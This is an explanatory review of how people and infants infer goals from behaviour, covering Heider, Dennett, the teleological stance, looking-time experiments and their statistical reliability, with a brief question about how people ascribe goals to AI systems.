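# How people infer goals from behaviour: infant teleology, inverse planning and the goals ascribed to AI systems

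## What it means to see a goal in behaviour

Goal attribution means treating a behaviour as aimed at an end state and using that end state to explain or predict the behaviour. People do this all day, mostly without noticing, with other people, pets, cartoon characters and machines. Philosophers disagree about what justifies it. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the 1940s, and developmental psychologists have traced it back into the first year of life.

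A dot moves across a screen towards a square, with a wall between them. When it reaches the wall, the dot jumps over it and carries on until it touches the square.

An observer could report only that the dot moved right, followed an arc, moved again and stopped. She could also see a fixed routine of sliding, hopping and sliding again that the dot performs wherever it is. Or she could say that the dot jumped over the wall to get to the square, which treats the movement as an action with a goal. Many adults would go further and say that the dot wanted to be next to the square and thought the wall was solid.

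All of these descriptions fit what happened. They differ in their level of description, meaning whether they describe a system in terms of its mechanism, a habit, the aim of one action or a lasting goal. A single jump gives no reason to prefer one level to another. People who hold different descriptions expect different things only when something changes.

| Description of the dot | If the wall disappears | If the square moves | If the wall disappears out of the dot's sight |
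|---|---|---|---|
| Motion only | No expectation without a law for the motion | No expectation without a law for the motion | No expectation without a law for the motion |
| Fixed routine | It hops anyway | It goes to the old place | It hops anyway |
| Action aimed at the square | It goes straight | It goes to the new place | It goes straight |
| Belief and desire | It goes straight, if it has noticed | It goes to the new place, if it has noticed | It hops, still believing in the wall |

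A dot that hops when there is no obstacle may be acting from habit or from a false belief that there is one, and an observer would need to see more cases to tell which.

Goals can also be broader or narrower. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, use the example of someone making coffee, which breaks down into sub-goals such as fetching and heating water, and further into single movements such as grasping a cup. If the person then reaches for the tea bags, an observer will decide that the goal is making tea instead, but may still think the larger goal is to offer a guest a hot drink.

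### One end, many routes

Fritz Heider, a psychologist at Smith College in Massachusetts, studied how to choose between such descriptions before he studied how people do it. In *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories*, Heider (1939) imagined a particle that passes through three points in a row. Its path can truthfully be described as towards one object, away from another, or at right angles to some line. To find out what the particle is "really" doing, one can put it down somewhere else and watch. If it heads for the same object from the new spot, "towards that object" is the description to keep, because it holds across starting points.

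Heider did not think the test would always decide between two descriptions. A description of a gas and a description of its molecules can both hold up across situations, as can descriptions of a group and of its members. He observed that in such cases people often choose by general preferences rather than evidence, such as favouring whatever is closest to the observer and avoiding explanations of a change that rely on anything distant in space or time.

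He also noticed that behaviour is often regular only in its outcome. A rat can press a lever with countless different movements, yet the rate at which it gets the lever down changes in a lawful way. This pattern, in which different routes lead to the same end, is called equifinality. It recurs throughout Heider's later work on how people understand one another. In *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, Reisenzein and Rudolph summarize his 1958 book as presenting people as goal-directed agents whose varied actions reflect their intentions.

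Equifinality alone is not enough for a goal, however. The standard illustration, which appears in *Equifinality*, an online psychology text, is a marble in a round-bottomed bowl. Wherever it starts, it settles at the lowest point, which can be explained without a goal. Unlike the dot, which went over the wall, the marble does not adjust to obstacles. A slow marble stops behind a matchstick glued across its path, a few centimetres short of the bottom.

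Heider then worked with Marianne Simmel to study what observers see. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), they made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. They showed it to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, commonly about two men and a woman.

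A second group of 36 viewers were told to treat the shapes as persons, so their answers are not evidence that people see agents unprompted. But the answers show how closely viewers can agree on the details. Thirty-five used words like "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc entered the house for protection or out of fear. A third group of 44, with similar instructions, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied widely. One viewer described the large triangle as a prisoner, and another as a landlord showing his house.

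The agreement in the second group came largely from context. Viewers see the disc as hiding when it enters the house during the fight, and the large triangle as pursuing it when the triangle follows. Heider and Simmel concluded that observers can infer a motive from a movement only when they see the movement among other events. Their film does not show how often people see goals in motion of any kind, since they built it out of fights, chases and escapes. They used such words in their own list of scenes because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

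### Dennett's three stances

Heider and Simmel set aside whether their viewers' interpretations were correct, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett began by asking when such an interpretation is any good. His paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a system will do from its material state and the laws of nature. Someone taking the design stance ignores the material and assumes that the system will do what its design requires. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want given its purpose, and expects it to act in ways that would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) illustrates the first two stances with an alarm clock.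 Anyone can tell from the dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what it would do if pumped full of liquid helium requires physics.

Dennett's 1971 paper illustrates the intentional stance with a chess computer. The best machines of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict their moves from the program. An opponent could still work out the best move and expect the machine to make it. Dennett treats the choice of stance as a practical decision, so the same person might, without inconsistency, take the design stance when rewriting the program and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

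Anyone is free to treat an object as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, but how well this stance works is a matter of objective fact. Dennett used a lectern in a lecture hall to raise the worry that the stance could be applied to anything. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and desires above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and it does. The prediction is accurate but useless, because everyone already knew that the lectern would not move, and Dennett had picked its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance is useful only insofar as it adds to what we could already predict.

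Dennett went further and held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. One can use the predictive test without accepting that. A separate argument for taking the patterns seriously relies on equifinality. Martians might be able to predict, by physics alone, every finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. If they did not see that countless other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market, they would have missed something real about what they were watching.

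The intentional stance has a weakness that appears when its predictions fail. As Dennett remarked, people then tend to keep assuming that the person is rational and first adjust the beliefs and desires they ascribed. They conclude that he must not have heard, or that she must care about something else. Often they are right, but an observer with enough freedom to make such adjustments after the event can make any behaviour seem rational. Her explanation then has no more predictive value than saying that a lectern stays put because it wants to.

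### The teleological stance

"It jumped in order to reach the square" does not fit neatly into Dennett's scheme, because it includes an end but no belief or desire. The developmental psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this way of interpreting behaviour the teleological stance. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) defines it as a system that relates three aspects of reality: an action, a goal state and the constraints of the situation. For the dot, these are the jump, contact with the square, and the wall.

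The principle of efficient action connects the action, the goal state and the situation. It is the expectation that an agent will reach its goal by the most efficient means its situation allows. (Gergely and Csibra call it the principle of rational action.) The goal state explains the action if and only if the action is the most efficient one available for reaching that state in that situation. Jumping meets this condition when a wall is in the way but not when the wall is gone, and infants of nine and twelve months look longer at a ball that keeps jumping without the wall.

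Csibra and Gergely point out in *Teleological understanding of actions* that a path can only be the shortest path *to* somewhere, so an infant who expects the shortest path has already assigned the movement an end point. Infants also consider more than length when judging efficiency. They treat a sequence with fewer steps as more efficient than one with more, and they may accept a detour as better than an effortful squeeze through a narrow gap.

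Because the principle ties the three elements together, an observer who knows two of them can infer the third. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, uses the example of a bottle of wine. If we know that someone wants the wine and we see a cork in the bottle, we expect them to use a corkscrew. If we see the corkscrew and the cork, we infer that they want the wine. And if we see someone drilling a corkscrew into an opaque bottle, we assume there is a cork we cannot see, since the action would otherwise make no sense.

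Schachner and Carey (2013) note that the same logic can count against a goal, since movements that are a poor means to an end are evidence that the agent was not pursuing it. To the usual examples of reaching and walking they add dance and ritual, which are awkward cases for the principle. A dancer who spins across a stage is not trying to get to the other side, so an observer has to fall back on describing a routine or look for a different sort of goal.

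The observer does not have to think about the agent's mind to do any of this. She compares the wall, the jump and the contact as she herself sees or imagines them, so she reasons only about states of the world. A belief-desire explanation places the same three elements in the agent's mind. In Csibra's account, the goal becomes the content of a desire, the constraints become the content of beliefs, and the action becomes an intention.

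### From goals to beliefs and desires

Researchers disagree about how the two kinds of explanation are related. Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, begin with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" cites a state that comes after the crossing and makes sense of it. "It wanted to be on the other side" cites a state of the chicken that comes before the crossing, as a cause would. Yet people judge the second answer much as they judge the first. They check whether crossing was sensible given the want, not whether the want was a necessary condition of the crossing. Csibra and Gergely infer that every belief-desire explanation contains a teleological one, because the observer first finds a goal that makes the behaviour reasonable and then places that goal in the agent's mind.

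Csibra and Gergely favour the view that children first explain behaviour by goals and facts, and later extend this system to include states that exist only in somebody's head. They also considered that goal explanations might be unrelated to mental ones, might be shorthand for them, or might derive from an earlier grasp of other people's intentions. The extension helps when an agent acts on a false belief or plays pretend, because the action then looks reasonable only in light of the situation the agent believes in or imagines. It also lets the child change what someone does by telling them something, where before she could only put an obstacle in the way.

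The jumping-ball test cannot show which of these views is right, because as long as an agent's beliefs match the facts, an observer who reasons about the facts and one who reasons about the beliefs will expect the same behaviour. Infants who pass the test may or may not be attributing mental states, and Csibra and Gergely acknowledged that their evidence was compatible with both views.

Csibra and Gergely reasoned that if goal explanations were only shorthand for mental-state explanations, autistic children, who have specific difficulty with tests of mental-state attribution, should also have trouble attributing goals. By 2003 Csibra could cite studies in which autistic people attributed goals to animated shapes just as typical children did. This is good evidence that the two abilities are separable, but weaker evidence that one develops from the other.

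Later evidence has weakened the argument from timing. In 1998 Csibra and Gergely could say that infants interpret actions by their goals at nine months, well before they show any sign of attributing beliefs. In their later chapter, they cite evidence that seven-month-olds register what another individual believes, but they leave open whether infants under one year use that ability when they judge actions. They also suggest that adults normally consider mental states only when they have reason to think that an agent has the facts wrong. If so, the word "wants" in ordinary speech often refers only to a goal and a situation.

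That ambiguity matters for AI systems. Even infants attribute goals to things without a human body, such as robots, boxes, balls and flat shapes on a screen. But people get most of their practice on humans and other animals, whose basic goals (food, comfort, survival) they largely know in advance, and they can soon correct a bad guess by watching what the person or animal does next. Someone who says that a chatbot wants to please its user may mean a mechanism, a trained habit, the aim of one reply, a lasting goal, or a full set of beliefs and desires. Each of these supports different expectations about what the chatbot will do in an untested situation. Which of these descriptions do people use for AI systems, and how useful are they?

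## Experiments on infants' expectation of efficient action

Infants cannot say what they think a moving object is doing, so developmental psychologists measure how long they look at it. In the violation-of-expectation method, experimenters show an infant the same event repeatedly, and she looks at it for less and less time, which psychologists call habituation. The experimenters then show her new events that differ from one another as little as possible. If she looks at one of them for longer, they take this as a sign that she did not expect it.

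*The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes a typical procedure. An infant sits on a parent's lap in a dark room, a little over a metre from a small screen. An experimenter watches the infant's face through a camera and holds down a key for as long as the infant is looking. The animation repeats until the infant looks away for two seconds, which ends the trial. A computer tracks the looking times and counts the infant as habituated once the average over the latest three trials falls below half the average over the first three. This takes at least six trials, and it took an average of about 6.5 and 7.4 in the paper's two experiments.

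The parent then turns away from the screen with the infant for 30 seconds before the test events begin. During the test, parents keep their eyes shut so that they cannot influence the infant, and the experimenter does not know the order of the events. In one experiment, Biro and colleagues also excluded any infant who watched a test event for less than 2.5 seconds, because the two events looked the same for that long.

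An infant may look longer at something for reasons unrelated to expectation, such as fast motion. In *The violation-of-expectation paradigm*, Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024) distinguish conceptual interpretations, in which infants have expectations about the world and reason with them, from interpretations based on lower-level processes such as familiarity. They accept a conceptual interpretation when the experiment has appropriate controls, and acknowledge that this position is not theory-neutral.

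### The jumping circle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and colleagues (1995) showed one-year-olds a version of the dot and the wall. A small circle approached a large one, jumped over a rectangle between them and stopped beside the large circle. The circles had no faces or limbs, but they looked lively because the small one started moving by itself and the two took turns swelling and shrinking, as if responding to each other. According to Gergely's *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, adults who watched the animation immediately described the small circle as jumping over the obstacle to reach the large one.

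After habituation, the rectangle disappeared. In one test event the small circle made its usual jump, now over empty space, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the old jump, and the straight path did not revive their interest. An infant who had registered only how the circle moved should have found the straight path more interesting, because it was new.

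Infants in the control group saw the same jump during habituation, but the rectangle stood behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. The two groups therefore differed only in whether the jump had been necessary. The control group then saw the same two test events and looked at both for about equally long. If infants simply enjoyed watching things jump, this group should have looked longer at the jump too.

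Like the circle in the main display, the control group's small circle moved by itself, reacted to the other circle and ended up beside it every time. But infants who saw it take a pointless detour formed no expectation about what it would do next. Biro and colleagues conclude that such signs of life are not enough to make infants see a goal.

Nine-month-olds showed the same pattern as one-year-olds, and experiments with real hands instead of circles gave similar results. Csibra describes an experiment by Woodward and Sommerville (2000) in which a hand touched one of two transparent boxes, opened it and took out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before, which now held the other toy, than when it touched the other box. Another group saw the same movements with the toys in front of the boxes, so opening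 a box did not help to get them. These infants did not expect the hand to go to the toy's new position.

Efficiency also affects what infants copy, which is useful evidence because it does not depend on looking times. In a 2002 experiment by Gergely and colleagues, an adult lit up an object on a table by touching it with her forehead. Most fourteen-month-olds who saw this copied her, but only a minority did so when she was holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. Csibra's explanation is that these infants thought she used her head because her hands were busy, and since their own hands were free, they had no reason to do the same.

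### The Premacks' objection

Premack and Premack (1997), in *Motor competence as integral to attribution of goal*, accepted that infants had attributed a goal to the circle but denied that rationality played a part. On their account, infants see a goal when a self-propelled object keeps heading in one direction, follows a path to a likely target, or moves more vigorously than normal. Infants then expect the object to adjust if circumstances change, because things with goals can control their own movements.

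The Premacks held that taking the shorter route once the barrier is gone shows the same motor competence as turning right when the target turns right. They also objected to the idea that infants credit the circle with beliefs. They argued that most such adjustments follow automatically from perceiving a change, so a belief would not correctly explain even an adult's behaviour.

Their last complaint was that the original account excluded irrational agents. If infants see goals only in rational behaviour, they cannot see an agent as pursuing a goal badly. They asked what infants would make of a ball that jumps higher than it needs to or does flips on the way over, or of a little man who cleans his glasses as he walks and does not look where he is going.

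Gergely and Csibra replied in the same volume of the journal. They pointed out that the 1995 paper had expressly denied that its results implied that infants attribute beliefs and desires, but they accepted that the phrase "intentional stance" might have been misleading and replaced it with "teleological stance". On irrational agents, they argued that infants assess the rationality of the action, not of the agent. If George stumbles, people stop looking for a purpose in the stumble rather than conclude that he is irrational.

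Gergely and Csibra argued mainly from the control group. The direction of movement, the target and the vigour of the jump were the same in both displays, so an account based on those cues has to predict that infants will attribute a goal in both. Yet the Premacks agreed that the control infants had not attributed one, and could say only that the reason was an empirical question. Gergely and Csibra added that the Premacks' notion of "appropriate" adjustment explains the data only if "appropriate" means the same as "rational" in Gergely and Csibra's own account.

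The reply is right on this point, because the control group shows that efficiency matters when infants decide whether a movement has a goal at all, not only when they later predict how the agent will pursue it. But the Premacks were right to ask about clumsy agents. To an adult, a ball that jumps too high still seems to be going somewhere, but a strict reading of the principle of efficient action implies that it has no goal.

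### Inferring what is out of sight

The jumping circle experiment tests only whether infants can use the principle of efficient action to predict a new action when they know the goal and can see the situation. *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively* (Csibra, Biro and colleagues, 2003) tests whether they can also use it to infer goals and situations they have not seen.

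In the experiment with an unseen goal, the researchers showed infants a large ball following a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers and left the screen. The large ball was too big to fit, so it went round the barriers and continued in the same direction until it also left the screen. Adults see this as a chase, although the large ball never catches the small one.

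In one test the gap was wider. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the large ball still took its detour than when it followed the small ball through. In another test, with different infants, the screen revealed the area where the balls had disappeared, and the small ball stopped there. The infants looked longer when the large ball swerved past the small one and left than when it stopped beside it. The infants had apparently inferred that the large ball was trying to reach the small one and would take the easiest available route. Wagner and Carey (2005) later replicated the finding in *12-month-old infants represent probable endings of motion events*.

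In the test of the unseen situation, the experimenters again showed the jumping ball, but covered the space beneath its jump with a screen. They then removed the screen to show either an obstacle or empty space. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the space was empty. A ball can physically jump over empty space, so the missing obstacle is surprising only to someone who assumed that the ball had a reason to jump. Infants' knowledge of solid objects therefore does not easily explain the result.

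These inferences seem to develop towards the end of the first year. Csibra and colleagues found that infants' ability to infer what they could not see changed between nine and twelve months. By thirteen months, infants can make such inferences after a single viewing, as Csibra and Gergely report from an experiment by Southgate and Csibra (2009).

Infants find it harder to act on a goal that somebody has failed to reach. Meltzoff (1995) showed eighteen-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do something with an unfamiliar object. When the infants got the object, they completed the action instead of copying the failure. Twelve-month-olds do not do this. Csibra suggests that infants must not only attribute a goal in this task but also replace the ending they saw with one they inferred.

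### Choosing between objects

When a hand reaches across a bare table, there is no obstacle to avoid, so its path gives little evidence about efficiency, but the reach can still reveal a goal if there is more than one object to reach for. Amanda Woodward (1998) showed six- and nine-month-olds a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys. She then swapped the toys behind a screen. In one test event the hand went to the old place and grasped the new toy, and in the other it went to the new place and grasped the old toy. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the new toy. They had connected the hand with a particular toy rather than with a place or a direction of movement.

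Csibra warns that infants may distinguish one outcome from another without understanding that the hand moved *in order to* get the toy. Gergely and Csibra had raised the same difficulty when the Premacks proposed to test goal attribution by moving a ball's target, since infants might merely associate the ball with the thing it usually ends up touching. If infants showed the opposite pattern, one could say that they took the old location to be the goal.

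However, Woodward found that infants did not look longer at the change of toy when a rod, a mechanical claw, a flat panel or a gloved hand approached the toy, or when the back of a hand dropped onto it. If infants had only associated the moving thing with the toy, they should have looked longer in these cases too. Woodward concluded that infants of this age see goals only in familiar human actions.

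Király and colleagues (2003) call this the "narrow scope" view. They challenged it by repeating the back-of-the-hand experiment, but this time the hand also moved the toy to another place. When the strange movement had this conspicuous effect, even six-month-olds treated it as directed at the toy. Biro and Leslie (2007) found the same with a poking hand when they varied how it reached its target. So the action does not have to be familiar, although infants have seen so many hands that they may be using other knowledge about them.

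Infants seem to have a single notion of a goal, which they infer both from what an agent chooses and from how efficiently it acts. Csibra and Gergely describe later experiments in which infants worked out a goal from an efficient action and then used it to predict which of two objects the agent would choose. When the two kinds of evidence conflicted, infants tended to rely on efficiency.

### Straight paths, short paths and cheap ones

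A sceptic can explain the jumping-circle result without assuming that infants understand effort. Infants might expect agents to take the shortest path, or they might rely on an even cruder rule, that agents go straight towards things when nothing is in the way.

Southgate, Johnson and Csibra (2008) provided the evidence that infants also take account of the number of steps. According to Csibra and Gergely's summary of the study, infants expected the more efficient action even when it was physically impossible for a person, because they did not yet know enough about what human bodies can do. They could not have learned to expect an impossible movement by watching how people normally move.

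Liu and Spelke (2017), in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*, tested the rule about straight paths by blocking the straight path. A red ball with eyes and a smiling mouth set off towards a blue cone, but a barrier fell in front of it. The ball backed away, approached again and leapt over the barrier. During habituation the barriers were 6, 5 or 3 units high, and the ball always rose 3.5 units above them. In the test the barrier was only 1 unit high, and the ball either cleared it by the same margin, with a jump of 4.5 units, or repeated its highest leap of 9.5 units.

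Both paths were curved, so an infant who knew only that agents go straight would have had no reason to prefer either. The infants looked longer at the high leap (top row), even though it was the familiar one. Each row is for a different group of 20 six-month-olds.

| What infants saw during habituation | What they saw in the test | Mean looking time, high jump | Mean looking time, low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
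| Tall barriers in the ball's way | Low barrier in its way | 16.2 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Tall barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier beyond the cone | 11.2 seconds | 12.8 seconds |
| Tall barriers beyond the cone | Low barrier in its way | 12.5 seconds | 10.2 seconds |

All the jumps lasted 0.9 seconds, so the ball moved faster when it jumped higher. Infants might have looked longer for that reason alone. The group in the middle row saw the same movements with every barrier beyond the cone, and their looking times for high and low jumps did not differ significantly. However, the evidence that this group differed from the one in the top row was fairly weak (p = 0.042, and 0.081 without one influential infant).

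The group in the bottom row is the most informative. These infants had repeatedly watched the ball leap with nothing in its way, so they could not have learned that this ball was efficient or that the height of its jumps depended on a barrier. When a barrier first blocked its path, they still looked longer at the unnecessarily high leap. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants have a general expectation that agents minimize effort, and that watching an agent waste effort suspends this expectation only for the situation in which it happened.

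This partly answers the Premacks. Infants still expect efficient action from an agent that has behaved inefficiently, even though they may be unable to predict what it will do while its situation stays the same. It also suggests that infants in the 1995 control group were judging one odd piece of behaviour more than the circle itself. But the displays differ in ways that may matter. Liu and Spelke's ball had a face and began each trial by heading directly for the cone, so infants had some evidence of a goal before they saw any wasted effort.

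The experiments show that infants can rank curved paths, but the lower jump was also the shorter path. Liu and Spelke acknowledge that infants may have compared only the paths' length or indirectness, without considering physical or planning effort. The finding about the number of steps therefore remains the best evidence against a rule based purely on distance. Neither study shows whether infants weigh the effort an action takes against the value of its goal.

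### What kinds of things infants attribute goals to

Psychologists disagree about whether infants must recognize something as a person, or at least as an agent, before they look for a goal in its behaviour. Meltzoff and Moore proposed that infants are born able to map human actions onto their own and to project goals on that basis. In a study by Meltzoff, eighteen-month-olds inferred a goal from a person's failed actions but not from a mechanical device's. But other researchers found that fifteen-month-olds completed the failed actions of a non-human agent if it had a face, moved by itself and responded to what others did.

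Premack (1990) proposed a broader criterion, self-propulsion, under which infants treat anything that appears to move by itself as intentional. Others have added responsiveness. For example, twelve-month-olds will follow the "gaze" of a non-human object if it reacts to their movements and sounds. Beier and Carey (2013) argue that infants have more than one mechanism for detecting agents, with separate ones for interactions between others and interactions with the infant herself.

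Biro and colleagues defend a third view, that infants attribute a goal to anything whose movement satisfies the principle of efficient action, without first having to identify it as a person or an agent. Infants learn only later that things with goals usually have faces and move by themselves.

Signs of agency and signs of a goal can appear in different objects. Biro and colleagues illustrate this with an animation by Rochat and others (1997), in which one disc changed speed and direction unpredictably and another followed it at a constant speed. Anyone judging by spontaneous movement would think the disc being chased was the living thing. The chaser moved predictably, but it was the one that kept adjusting its path to reach a goal.

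Experiments with very young infants give a mixed picture at first sight. The entries below come from the studies that Biro and colleagues review.

| What moved | Age of infants | What it did | Did they attribute a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 6 and 9 months | Grasped the same one of two toys each time | Yes |
| Rod, claw or flat panel | 6 and 9 months | Approached the same one of two toys each time | No |
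| Self-propelled box | 5.5 months | Approached the same one of two objects each time | Yes |
| Person or humanoid robot | 6.5 months | Got past an obstacle to reach a goal | Yes |
| Self-propelled box | 6.5 months | Got past an obstacle without varying its approach | No |
| Self-propelled box | 6 months | Went round an obstacle, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right | Yes |

The last three entries suggest what the unsuccessful box lacked. Kamewari and colleagues (2005) found that young infants expected efficient action from the person and the robot but not from the box. In *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, Csibra (2008) suspected that the box's unvarying behaviour, rather than its lack of human features, explained this result. When he let the box take different routes around the obstacle, infants of about the same age expected it to act efficiently.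 He concluded that variable behaviour is the most important single cue to a goal-directed agent.

The varied routes gave infants evidence of equifinality, which the unvarying box had not. Similarly, Biro and Leslie found that older infants attributed a goal to a wooden rod when it moved by itself and had a conspicuous effect on its target. Six-month-olds did so only if the rod also varied its approach. Shimizu and Johnson (2004) found that infants needed even more cues to attribute a goal to a faceless oval object, which had to move by itself, respond to others and turn from one toy towards the other, as though choosing.

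None of these experiments separates efficiency from self-propulsion, because the boxes and rods that produced the effect all appeared to move by themselves. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) removed this cue in *Goal attribution without agency cues*. In the display that Biro and colleagues describe, a ball flew in from off screen, so infants could not see what had set it moving. It followed a smooth arc, as if thrown, passing just over a column and landing next to a target. The height of the column changed from trial to trial, and the height of the arc always changed to match.

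When the column disappeared, nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer if the ball repeated its old arc than if it flew straight to the same spot. They attributed a goal to the ball even though it showed no sign of moving under its own power. In a control condition, the column hung in the air and left the straight route open. The height of the ball's arc still varied just as much with the column, but the infants formed no expectation about its next flight and attributed no goal to it. Infants therefore take variation in behaviour as evidence of a goal only when it makes the action efficient.

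To test the self-propulsion theory, Biro and colleagues showed infants what set an object moving, since infants might otherwise assume that it moved by itself. In their first experiment, 42 twelve-month-olds watched a yellow ball roll into a red one and knock it into the air. The red ball flew just over a column of varying height and landed beside a blue ball. When the column was removed, the infants again looked significantly longer at the unnecessary arc than at the straight path. They still attributed a goal to the red ball, even though they had seen the yellow ball set it moving. But Biro and colleagues report no separate control group for this display, so the conclusion relies partly on the controls in earlier studies.

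Self-propulsion did matter when the behaviour was ambiguous. In a second experiment, 83 twelve-month-olds saw the red ball travel in a straight line to the blue one. With no obstacle in the way, they could not tell whether it would adjust its path. For one group, the red ball moved as soon as the yellow ball hit it, as a struck billiard ball would. For the other, it waited half a second, which made it appear to set off by itself. In the test, infants saw the red ball jump over a new obstacle, bump into it, or hop when there was no obstacle.

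The infants who had seen the struck ball looked about equally long at all three events. This is odd if people resort to goals only when physical explanations fail, because a struck ball should bump into whatever is in its way. These infants seem to have had no firm expectation, either physical or goal-based. Those who had seen the delayed start did not distinguish between jumping and bumping. They looked longer at the pointless hop than at the other two events, but only in two of the six presentation orders.

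Biro and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggested afterwards that the ball's movement fitted two goals, reaching the blue ball and getting away from the yellow one, and that a ball that bumps into an obstacle has still got away. To test whether different infants had inferred different goals, they calculated how much longer each infant looked at the hop than at the jump, and how much longer at the hop than at the bump. The two differences were strongly correlated (r = 0.825), which they took to mean that individual infants had considered both goals possible. But both differences include the time spent looking at the hop, so they would correlate to some extent even if looking times for the jump and the bump were unrelated.

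Infants can attribute a goal to an object that does not propel itself, and self-propulsion alone is not enough for them to identify one. But self-propulsion makes them more inclined to look for a goal when the movement is ambiguous. Biro and colleagues compare this tendency to a statistical prior, and leave open whether infants are born with it or learn it during their first year by watching what moves and where it goes.

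## How reliable the infant evidence is and where the expectation comes from

Many of these experiments tested only 20 to 30 infants per group. Some sceptics object that samples this small give noisy results, and that researchers may have mistaken the noise for real effects. Others accept that looking times differ but suspect that infants simply look longer at whatever is visually new.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) tested both objections in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* by pooling 76 experiments with 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months. The experiments came from 33 papers, five of them unpublished, and tested what infants expect of solid objects or of single agents. The pool includes experiments by Biro and colleagues and by Liu and Spelke, but not those in the 1995 jumping-circle paper or Woodward's 1998 paper. Kunin and colleagues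 needed the mean and variance of looking times on three specific trials, which many papers do not report.

### Unexpected or merely new

The three trials were the last one before the test, the first expected test event and the first unexpected one. In the jumping-circle experiment, the expected event is the straight path, which is new to the infant, and the unexpected event is the familiar jump. Comparing the trials in pairs gives two effects, which Kunin and colleagues expressed in seconds, as ratios and in standard deviations of looking time.

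| | Response to the unexpected | Response to visual novelty |
|---|---|---|
| How they computed it | Unexpected event minus expected event | Expected event minus last trial before the test |
| Extra looking time | 2.1 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Ratio of looking times | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Standardized effect (95% interval) | 0.290 (0.208 to 0.372) | 0.239 (0.109 to 0.369) |
| Experiments with a positive effect | 62 of 76 | 49 of 76 |
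| What predicted a larger effect | Younger infants | Habituating infants instead of showing a fixed number of trials |

The two effects did not differ significantly in size. If infants were responding to visual novelty in both cases, factors that strengthen one effect should also strengthen the other, but they did not. The clearest evidence is that infants who habituated in fewer trials reacted more strongly to a visually new event, while habituation speed made no difference to their reaction to an unexpected one. Both effects are calculated using the looking time for the expected event, so Kunin and colleagues also estimated them together in one model and found the same pattern.

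This is good evidence against the novelty objection. It is weaker evidence about what infants expect, because the pooled studies show both agents that waste effort and balls that float in mid-air, and the effect would also be positive if infants followed a crude rule about straight paths. Only the control conditions in particular experiments can exclude that explanation. The age result is also hard to interpret, since researchers may design simpler displays for younger infants.

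The signs of publication bias are mixed. In one test, small, imprecise studies reported larger effects than precise ones for unexpected events, but not for visual novelty, which nobody had been trying to publish. Another test found no sign that significant results are over-represented. Correcting for possible bias lowers the effect of unexpected events from 0.290 to 0.166 or 0.228, depending on the method, and both figures are clearly above zero.

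### What a small sample can show

A real effect can be too small for a typical experiment to detect reliably. Suppose that infants' looking times at the two test events correlate at 0.5. By a standard power calculation (not one of Kunin and colleagues' figures), an experiment with 20 infants would then have about a 23% chance of finding a significant difference if the true effect were 0.29. With 30 infants the chance would be about a third, and reaching 80% would take about 95 infants. If the correlation is 0.7, the chances are about 36% with 20 infants and 51% with 30, and 58 infants are enough for 80%. Researchers can improve these odds by averaging over several test trials, and some displays surely produce larger effects than others.

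Low power makes positive results look too strong. Under the first assumption, a difference among 20 infants reaches significance only if it is at least 0.47 standard deviations, over 60% larger than the pooled estimate. So the difference in seconds reported by any one small experiment is probably too large, even when the effect is real.

Small samples also weaken null results, on which this literature relies heavily. A control group of 20 infants with an average-sized expectation would still show no significant difference about three times out of four. The main group and the control group therefore have to differ significantly from each other. It is not enough that the main group looked significantly longer at one event and the control group did not. In Liu and Spelke's experiment with the leaping ball, the comparison between groups was borderline.

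### Sticky mittens

At around five months, about when they learn to reach for things themselves, infants start to treat other people's reaches as aimed at objects. Liu (2021) describes a prevailing theory that infants learn to understand other people's movements through their own. In one version, seeing an action activates the observer's own motor programme for it, including its goal, so an infant without that programme would see only a moving hand.

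Three-month-olds can swipe at a toy but cannot pick it up, so Sommerville, Woodward and Needham (2005) gave them mittens with Velcro palms that stuck to toys on contact. Some infants played with the mittens before they watched a person grasp a toy, and others only afterwards. Only the infants who played first paid attention to which toy the person was after. Infants who had made more contact with the toys were also more sensitive to the person's goal.

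In later experiments by Gerson and Woodward, infants who only watched someone else use sticky mittens did not show the effect. *Advances in understanding the perception-production link* (Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff, 2025) cites this as evidence that the training does more than give infants extra chances to see a grasp.

Skerry, Carey and Spelke (2013) extended the method to test sensitivity to efficiency in *First-Person Action Experience Reveals Sensitivity to Action Efficiency in Prereaching Infants*. After mittens training, three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier for an object. When the barrier was gone, they looked longer if she still took the roundabout path than if she reached straight for the object. Untrained infants looked about equally long at both reaches.

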